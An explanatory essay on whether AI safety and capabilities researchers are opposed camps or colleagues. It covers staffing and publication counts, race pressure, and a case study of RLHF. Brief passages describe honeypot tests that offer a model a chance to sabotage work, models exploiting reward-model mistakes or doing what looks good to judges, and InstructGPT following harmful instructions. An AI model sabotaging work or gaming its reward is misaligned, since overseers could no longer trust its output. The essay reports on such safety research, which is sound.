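# Are AI safety and capabilities researchers at odds, or mostly colleagues in the same companies?

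## Three questions inside one dispute

AI capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. AI safety research aims to prevent those systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against human intentions. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. The companies that build the most powerful models employ both kinds of researchers, and some jobs combine the two, though people often describe the safety and capabilities communities as opposed camps.

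An engineer who changes the data in a training run so that a model of the same size solves more programming problems is doing capabilities research. The "honeypot" tests at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are a clear example of safety research. As Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe them in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the testers start from a situation that arose in real use, give the model an opportunity to sabotage the work, and watch whether it does. The testers learn something about whether to trust the model, but the test does not make it more useful.

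*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, confines technical safety research to making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". That wording allows for work that does both. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI researchers demonstrate what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment researchers must show what nobody can make it do, even by trying hard. A score of 99.9 per cent is therefore a fine result for someone building a coding assistant, but someone who has to rule out a disaster will want to examine the other 0.1 per cent.

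Some work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a safety team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* gives the team's goal as building "safer, more capable base models", which are the models that pretraining produces. The team selects training data and designs model architectures to make safe behaviour the default. The engineer with the programming problems uses the same tools, and one change to the data could plausibly improve both safety and capabilities.

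### Where the work happens

Frontier companies, or labs, train the most capable general AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety researchers work at these companies, and also in universities, in government, and in non-profit institutes such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Casper and Mindermann list contributors from all four kinds of employer, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from Oxford and Tsinghua, and officials from the British, Korean and Japanese safety institutes. The contributors took part as individuals, so the list doesn't represent their employers' views. It also doesn't show how many researchers each sector employs.

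Government institutes mostly test models and study safeguards, and working at one does not make someone an opponent of the industry. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and companies give it access to leading models before release. People also move easily between sectors. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The American counterpart is part of NIST, the national standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include testing commercial systems for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers, and representing American interests abroad against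 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

Outsiders tend to blur the different kinds of work inside a frontier company. Pretraining staff build the base model. Post-training staff then shape how it behaves, such as whether it follows instructions and what it refuses. Product staff turn the result into something customers pay for, and policy staff write the rules for its use or deal with governments. A safety team is one assigned to safety research, testing or safeguards, and a large company has several. Anthropic's *Join our team* lists vacancies in alignment science, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), a "red team" that probes the company's own models for dangers, and safeguards against abuse by users. Most of the other vacancies are for neither safety nor capabilities researchers, since the company also needs salespeople, accountants and people to run data centres.

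Safety work at AI companies involves more than the safety teams. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a review process that draws on research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff before a new model is released. MATS Research, an organisation that trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found two separate tracks within frontier companies. Some people explore new safety methods, while others build those methods into the production model. Companies tend to fill the production posts from their existing engineers. These engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, so each of them has to balance safety and capability daily, even when no two groups are in dispute.

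### Employment, overlap and conflict

The dispute combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence: where safety and capabilities researchers work, how much their work overlaps, and whether they are in conflict. Counting staff by employer can answer the first question, at least roughly. Measuring overlap requires examining the research and what it changes. Judging whether the researchers are in conflict requires evidence of what they want and what they do when they cannot all have it.

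The answers to these questions can differ, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben work for the same company. Ben trains its next model to write better software, and Ana tests whether criminals could use that model to break into computer networks. Ana finds that they could and asks for a two-month delay. Ben thinks the risk is small and wants to release the model before a rival releases its own. They share an employer and much of their code, but they are in conflict over the release. Carla, who studies the same weakness at a university, would support the delay, so she and Ana agree without sharing an employer. Suppose Ben then gets the model to follow its instructions more exactly, including the instruction to refuse requests for help breaking into networks, and Ana's test results improve. Ben's work and Ana's now overlap, though they may still disagree about the release date.

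Much of the overlap is spillover, where a result sought for safety also makes models more capable or more marketable, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called the gains in capability "capabilities externalities" and illustrated them with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both have the better score, but B is otherwise no more capable than A, while C is more capable all round. C's safety benefit is much less clear, because a more capable system can avoid some accidents and cause others.

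In one of their examples, pretraining makes models more accurate and also more robust, meaning less prone to fail on unusual inputs. In another, researchers who train a model on users' preferences in the name of human values may simply get a smarter model, because users prefer smart models. (The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers.) A model can also become more truthful by knowing more, which is a gain in capability, or by becoming more honest about what it already knows.

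Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring a method's effect on both its safety goal and general performance, and reporting both results. They applied this to the safety goal of anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. More accurate image classifiers tended to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without improving accuracy.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined a similar question about the tests researchers use to measure safety. In about half of them, a model's safety score correlated strongly with its general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. The relation varied widely by subject. Scores for alignment and truthfulness rose with capability, scores for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had little relation to it, and scores for sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons were negatively correlated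 with it. These correlations are among models from 2024 or before. They cast doubt on some of the tests, since a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They cannot show that any particular safety project made models more capable, let alone that safety and capabilities researchers get along.

Job descriptions are more direct evidence of overlap, though less exact. Anthropic (2026) advertised for an engineer to work on post-training processes that improve its production models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety". Whoever took that job would be hard to classify as either a safety or a capabilities researcher.

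### Who might be in conflict with whom

Any conflict could be between safety and capabilities researchers, between safety staff and their own management, or between people inside the companies and critics outside. Reports of a "rift over safety" often don't specify which.

If the researchers themselves are at odds, safety and capabilities staff at the same company should disagree about decisions such as whether to release a model or slow down the next one. They should also compete for computing power and try to block one another's projects. Joint papers, moves between teams and shared public demands would be evidence against such a conflict. Friendliness is weak evidence either way, as Ana and Ben's lunches suggest. Shah and Farquhar report that their team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main model, and now works closely with the Gemini teams to get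 its methods into production. That is decent evidence of co-operation, but Shah and Farquhar are on the safety side and writing publicly about their own employer, and both sides wanted the projects they describe. Cases where a safety measure would hurt the product are a harder test.

A conflict with management would show in decisions. Executives might release a model over the objections of the people who tested it, withhold promised computing power, or close a safety team. If managers delay or cancel a release because of what a safety team found, even though this hurts the business, that is strong evidence against such a conflict. Having a safety team is only weak evidence, because a company might create one out of concern for either safety or appearances.

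Race pressure, the incentive not to slow down because a competitor would take the lead, affects this conflict more than the others. The people who set budgets and release dates feel it first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two effects. Fierce competition draws human and AI labour away from safety and into capabilities. It also shortens the useful life of each generation of models, so if a company replaces its systems twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each one and use it in their work. A company would feel both effects even if all its staff agreed about the risks. Setting a good example may not help much either. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that the company's standards may have little effect on rivals that do not trust it, as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require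 Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reported.

In November 2026 the news site Axios reported a dispute of this kind, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some of the argument is about keeping future models for internal use, and some is about whether to train new ones at all. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) adds that staff accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. Two dozen sources cannot establish how many employees hold these views. But the reported complaint sets employees against managers, and "employees" covers both safety and capabilities researchers. If capabilities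 staff share the worry, the story is evidence of conflict with management and against a conflict between the two research groups.

Critics outside the companies often object instead to safety-minded researchers working there at all. In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Later that month the essayist Scott Alexander disagreed in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development, but as a fallback he wants safety-minded companies to hold the lead and spend it on alignment research, so he rejects the idea that their safety-minded employees are obliged to quit. Bengio and Alexander both take the danger seriously but disagree about what a person who fears AI should do about it, and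 their disagreement could continue in much the same form without any capabilities researchers taking part.

Calls to resign and refusals to collaborate are therefore evidence of a split between insiders and outsiders, and perhaps within the safety community. Shared research agendas and companies' willingness to give outside testers access are evidence against a split between insiders and outsiders. Even this evidence needs careful interpretation, since a tester can accept access to a company's model and still publish a damning report.

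### The two views

On one view, the two kinds of researcher are at odds even if they get along personally. Each advance in capability leaves less time to learn how to control the systems that follow, so capabilities researchers hasten what safety researchers are trying to prevent. Working for the same company makes this worse, because safety methods help the company build and sell more powerful products. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a technical safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic can be expected to do harm, for reasons that include competitive pressure and the entanglement of safety with capability. People who hold this view sometimes compare such a researcher to an environmentalist employed by an oil company, and they take good relations between the two groups as a sign that the safety side has conceded too much.

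On the other view, they are mostly colleagues with different jobs. Someone has to make powerful AI safe, and much of that work requires access to the models. Google DeepMind's safety team told prospective applicants that its access to frontier models and computing power allows research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities, but they still call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive and want the two groups to work together as security engineers do with other software engineers. People who hold this view accept that there are arguments over release dates and computing power, but they regard them as the kind that colleagues have and think a safety researcher can do more about them from inside the company.

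## Counting the people and the papers

The case for doing safety research inside a frontier company depends partly on how many people already do it there and how many capabilities researchers they work beside. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (March 2026) gave "a rough estimate" of safety staffing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies then had more than 11,000 employees in total. About 373 of them, or 3.4 per cent, worked full-time on making the systems safe, according to the summary of her count in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*.

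Individual companies differ widely from the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures use the same definition as Olson's total, which isn't certain, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. A safety researcher at xAI who objected to a release would have had one or two safety colleagues to consult. OpenAI's 200 would be enough for several teams with different jobs and quite possibly different opinions.

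The tally also doesn't define a "safety" role, as Mentat notes, although alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (policing what users do with a product) are different jobs. Job titles are not a reliable guide, because companies have been dividing safety work among specialised posts close to security engineering or product safety, and many of these do not have "safety" in the title. A full-time count would leave out production engineers who do safety work alongside their other tasks, but might include somebody who reviews abuse reports all day and does no research. The true number of safety researchers could therefore be higher or lower than 373.

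### Safety staff as a share of researchers

The 3.4 per cent figure is safety staff as a share of all employees, including those who aren't researchers. A company that doubled its workforce by hiring sales staff would halve that share without changing what its researchers do or whom they work with.

Companies have been hiring in that direction. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the companies' open roles in early March 2026. "Go-to-market" roles (sales and help for business customers) made up 31 per cent of vacancies at Anthropic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 18 per cent. Research accounted for only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

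Denain and Hutcheson warn that vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff. One advertisement may produce ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. OpenAI started as a research laboratory and built up a sales force later, so researchers probably make up a much larger share of its staff than of its vacancies. Google's sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own and should have a higher proportion of researchers than the other companies.

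Calculating a share of researchers therefore requires an assumption about how many of the 11,000 are researchers. The estimate here uses a range of 10 to 40 per cent, counting the engineers who run experiments. That range covers both a company that mainly sells a product and one that still spends much of its effort on research. Some of the 373 probably work on policy or on abuse by users, so the table shows the result if all of them are researchers and if only half are.

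| Researchers among the 11,000 staff | Safety share if all 373 are researchers | Safety share if half of them are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (1,100 people) | 34 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 20 per cent (2,200 people) | 17 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 40 per cent (4,400 people) | 8 per cent | 4 per cent |

Treating the vacancy figures as staff figures would give 770 to 1,320 researchers, 28 to 48 per cent of them working on safety. That share seems far too high, which shows why vacancies can't stand in for staff.

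Safety researchers are a minority in every cell of the table, but their share ranges from one researcher in three to one in 24. At one in three, most capabilities researchers would work with safety researchers every week and know what worried them. At one in 24, many would seldom meet one, and the two groups would share little more than an employer. I think the true share is closer to one in 24 than to one in three, though the headcounts don't settle it.

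### The safety field as a whole

The most detailed count of the wider field is a September 2025 spreadsheet that estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation, counting two half-time workers as one. It lists 70 organisations working on technical safety, with about 620 FTEs active in 2025, and another 45 working on governance, policy and advocacy, with 489. In 2022, the same compiler estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

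The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an informed guess at each figure from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. These are some of the larger technical entries and all the frontier companies on the list.

| Organisation | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR (a non-profit that tests models) | 31 |
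| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Goodfire (an interpretability company) | 29 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |

xAI is absent. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40, which the compiler acknowledged as a mistake when a reader spotted it. Another version of the count has 604 active FTEs instead of 620.

Readers mainly objected that the spreadsheet counts the people who work at safety organisations, not everyone who works on safety. It leaves out a university researcher who spends half the week on new alignment methods and half on ordinary benchmarks, and one who works on safety full-time in a group that doesn't use the label. One reader suggested looking for more omissions at Chinese research institutes. Another noticed that the compiler had revised the figures for past years upwards, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the 2025 figure was 50 to 100 per cent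 too low.

Some entries look low. A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The AI Security Institute's technical staff is now more than double the spreadsheet's figure, though the institute may have grown since and not everyone there is necessarily a safety researcher by the compiler's definition. Other entries are too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has 25 FTEs on the governance list, but an employee thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI.

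The number is probably also out of date. An estimate from spring 2026 puts the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, more than three times the number working in the technical field in 2025. Many of them will not get jobs in the field. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and the share may be lower for other programmes.

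The growth rates are weaker evidence than the totals. The compiler fitted a curve in which technical FTEs grow by 21 per cent a year, but the underlying data list every organisation at its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader compared the 21 per cent with OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. But OpenAI's total includes its sales staff, so the comparison has the same fault as the 3.4 per cent figure.

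### How much of the field works at frontier companies

The four frontier companies in the spreadsheet employ 90 of its 620 technical FTEs, or 15 per cent. On those figures, about six in seven technical safety researchers work elsewhere.

Using Olson's count raises the companies' share of the field sharply, to 42 per cent. Her 373 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI replace the 85 FTEs counted at the first three. With Meta's five, the companies have 378 people in a field of 908.

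Most of the difference comes from OpenAI, which has 15 FTEs in the spreadsheet and about 200 safety staff in the reports that Mentat cites. Six months of hiring between the two counts could hardly explain that gap. The spreadsheet covers teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. Its OpenAI figure comes after 2024, when about half of the company's long-term safety staff left, according to a former employee. The larger figure presumably includes people who test products, build safeguards and enforce rules.

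It therefore seems reasonable to count only half of Olson's 373 as technical safety researchers, and to double the 530 FTEs outside the frontier companies, following the reader who thought the spreadsheet was up to 100 per cent too low.

| Assumption | At frontier companies | Whole field | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet as it stands | 90 | 620 | 15 per cent |
| Olson's 373 replace three company entries | 378 | 908 | 42 per cent |
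| Only half of the 373 count | 192 | 722 | 27 per cent |
| All 373 count, and the outside field doubles | 378 | 1,438 | 26 per cent |
| Half of the 373 count, and the outside field doubles | 192 | 1,252 | 15 per cent |

With both corrections, the share returns to 15 per cent. This is a coincidence and does not confirm the spreadsheet, because the field in the last row is twice as large. If the 373 include policy staff, it would be fairer to add the governance organisations too, and the companies' share would then be about 27 per cent.

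The companies would need more than 530 technical safety researchers to employ most of the field, and more still if the spreadsheet missed anyone who works elsewhere. So most safety researchers probably don't work for the companies that build the most powerful models, though a substantial minority do. Capabilities researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have safety researchers in the same company, but a safety researcher at METR or the AI Security Institute has no colleagues whose job is to train the next frontier model. "Mostly colleagues" may therefore be accurate within some companies but leave out most of the safety field.

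### Papers from companies and universities

An advantage of counting papers rather than people is that anyone can read a paper and dispute its label. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. The researchers roughly halved the collection by searching for words such as "alignment", "risk" and "benchmarking", then used an OpenAI model to decide which of the remaining papers dealt with safety and reliability.

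Many papers have authors at several institutions, so each institution gets credit for its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers, including 255 (about 17 per cent) on safety and reliability. The universities produced 3,578 papers, including 438 (about 12 per cent) on those subjects. Counting every paper whole changes the shares only slightly, to 15 per cent for the companies and 12 per cent for the universities.

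So the companies wrote 30 per cent of all the papers and 37 per cent of those on safety and reliability. Company researchers publish on safety at least as readily as academics at these universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities, so an academic who studies alignment will often build on company research or dispute it.

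However, most of the papers come from Google. Strauss and colleagues attribute 969 of the 1,527 papers to Google DeepMind, in which they include the rest of Google, compared with 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. The sample leaves out non-profits and government institutes, where much of the safety field works. It also seems to lack OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. The "safety and reliability" category is broader than research on preventing serious harm, since it includes bias, privacy and factual errors.

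Even with that breadth, the companies' papers concentrate on alignment and testing before release, while papers about bias come mainly from universities. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of academic ones cover areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where models already in use could do harm. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that puts catastrophic risk first, but they counted only topics, which is not enough to separate the two causes.

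Safety research looks much smaller under a narrower definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model assigned each paper one main subject based on its title and abstract. Safety meant aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. Work on the robustness of ordinary models was a separate category. Only 2,182 papers, about 3 per cent, counted as safety.

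Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so the number of safety papers grew from about 35 to about 1,290 a year. Safety and capabilities researchers now present their work at the same large conferences, under the same reviewing system. This brings them into some contact, but it is little evidence of what they think of one another.

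### What the companies leave unpublished

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure how the share of safety research had changed at three companies. The data are 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used Gemini to assign each title probabilities for the labels safety, capabilities and other, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company.

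Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to improve slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its output around 2023, and that a newcomer who looked only at recent publications might rank it equal to OpenAI. The samples are small, and the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap.

A reader then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. This matters for the main finding because, if Anthropic moved its alignment posts there over time, its safety share on the main blog would fall even if its researchers were publishing more about safety. Finke accepted the criticism and said a second version would be needed. Finke had already suggested that the share might also have fallen because people who work on products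 such as Claude Code had begun to write more.

The more general objection is that frontier companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. They have less reason to withhold safety work, so counting papers could overstate safety's share of research. A hypothetical company with ten safety projects and 90 capabilities projects might publish eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety would then make up 40 per cent of its publications but only 10 per cent of its research.

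Google DeepMind does a good deal of scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which it can publish freely. Those papers lower the share of its publications that are about safety, but that isn't evidence that it neglects the safety of its language models. Secrecy may also be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

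The same doubt applies to the 17 per cent for company papers. If the companies publish safety research more freely than capabilities research, 17 per cent is too high an estimate of the share of their effort that goes to safety. This figure and the range for researchers in the first table measure different things, so neither supports the other, even if 17 per cent lies inside that range.

### A split measured by co-authorship

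Co-authorship is a more direct measure of whether two groups work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used it to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with discrimination, accountability and other present harms of AI systems.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 had only safety terms ("pure" safety), 2,959 had only ethics terms ("pure" ethics), and just 609 had both (mixed). They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

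Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 per cent connected people on the same side. The network was far more divided than the ones they produced by shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two sides, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the same-side share to 90.7 per cent.

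Some of this clustering comes from the method. Two people who write two safety papers together, and nothing else, both get the safety label from the same papers that link them. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for that, so 83.1 per cent probably overstates how strongly researchers prefer partners from their own side. The scarcity of mixed papers is harder to attribute to the method.

Fields that seldom publish together are not necessarily in conflict, but safety and ethics researchers do disagree. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already harms, and some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The two sides also rely on different evidence. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers used automated metrics. Of the safety papers, 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect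 society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

The author counts also support the complaint that the 2025 spreadsheet missed people. Roytburg and Miller found 1,233 authors who had two or more papers and worked purely on safety, about twice the spreadsheet's 620 technical FTEs. Many will have been students or part-timers, and the study's list of safety terms was broad, but a good number must have done safety research at places the spreadsheet left out.

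Their network cannot show whether safety and capabilities researchers are similarly divided, because they discarded papers that concerned neither safety nor ethics. Applying the method to that question would take care. The technical report on a new model may list hundreds of people from every team, which would make safety and capabilities staff look like close collaborators even if they had never spoken. Capabilities researchers whose employer keeps their work secret would have few links to anyone, so they would look isolated even from safety colleagues who sit beside them. Records of who contributes to whose code and experiments would be a better source, but they belong to the companies.

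## A training method that served both aims

Researchers who worried about AI risk developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which helped set off a commercial race that some safety researchers regret. That history makes RLHF a good test of whether anyone can separate safety work from capabilities work.

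### How RLHF works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and gradually does more of whatever earned a high reward. This suits video games, which already have a score. For a task like scrambling an egg, an engineer has to invent a formula to measure how well the egg is scrambled, and a robot may score well on that formula while ruining the egg.

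RLHF replaces the formula with people, who choose the better of two outputs. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People need to judge only a small sample of the outputs, because the reward model scores the rest.

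If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the reward model's prediction is:

Probability that a person prefers A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives three clear steps and scores 2, while answer B rambles and scores 1. Then eᵃ is 7.39 and eᵇ is 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73 per cent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent, while a gap of three points would give 95 per cent. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

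The reward model's scores start out poor and improve as its predictions are compared with people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the person with the stained carpet picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31. The larger penalty produces a larger correction, which raises the scores of answers like B and lowers those of answers like A.

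### From backflips to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method practical for modern neural networks. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. On the first page, they gave a capabilities reason and a safety reason for the work, and the same experiments served both. Learning tasks without a clear reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and communicating people's real objectives to machines would help with concerns about misalignment.

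In those experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, Christiano and colleagues also taught the system new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward formula. They allowed for careless judges by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, which would lower the 73 per cent in the carpet example to 71.

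OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to the language model GPT-3. Because GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to follow instructions, it often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. The contractors wrote model answers, which the researchers used for a first round of extra training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave the reward model six to 36 pairs to learn from. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version, since a model that drifts can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They called the result InstructGPT.

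The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Training the largest InstructGPT model against the reward model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones.

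A method that lets a company please its customers with a model a hundredth of the size makes AI cheaper and more useful, so it counts as capabilities research as well as alignment research. But the small model had not learned more than the large one. On several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF at first made the models slightly worse than GPT-3, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the new training. RLHF seems mainly to have made the models' existing abilities easier to use. That matters a great deal to customers, but little to someone who measures only what a model knows.

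The safety gains were more mixed. When a task required InstructGPT to use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but tests for bias showed no significant improvement. It also followed harmful instructions, and when a user told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness first during training and acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse.

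They also found an early case of the reward model learning to reward the wrong behavior. Contractors had instructions to reward humility, which may partly explain why InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to a UBS study quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster.

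### Whether RLHF was a net gain for safety

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on RLHF with language models before leaving in 2021. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, his *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended the decision to work on RLHF. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, and they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Showing that it worked let people study harder problems, such as the risk that a system may learn to do what looks good to its judges rather than what is good. More ambitious schemes, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same methods.

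Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so had brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought this effect was small, because safety researchers were a small fraction of the people advancing AI and companies would have adopted RLHF or something like it once they needed it. His wild guess was that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

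One commenter thought this estimate was far too low, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it as a conversational assistant, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He said a model that simply imitated good conversations would have had much the same effect.

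The commenter then estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano accepted that share and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards the most powerful systems, and was more worried that Google and Microsoft would make the technology harder to regulate. All these figures are guesses, and they cover ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF's share of the effect depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without it.

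Two other OpenAI models seemed to offer evidence on that point. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in informal tests of conversation, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better from the day it came out. But text-davinci-003 may also have had different training data, so comparing it with text-davinci-002 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

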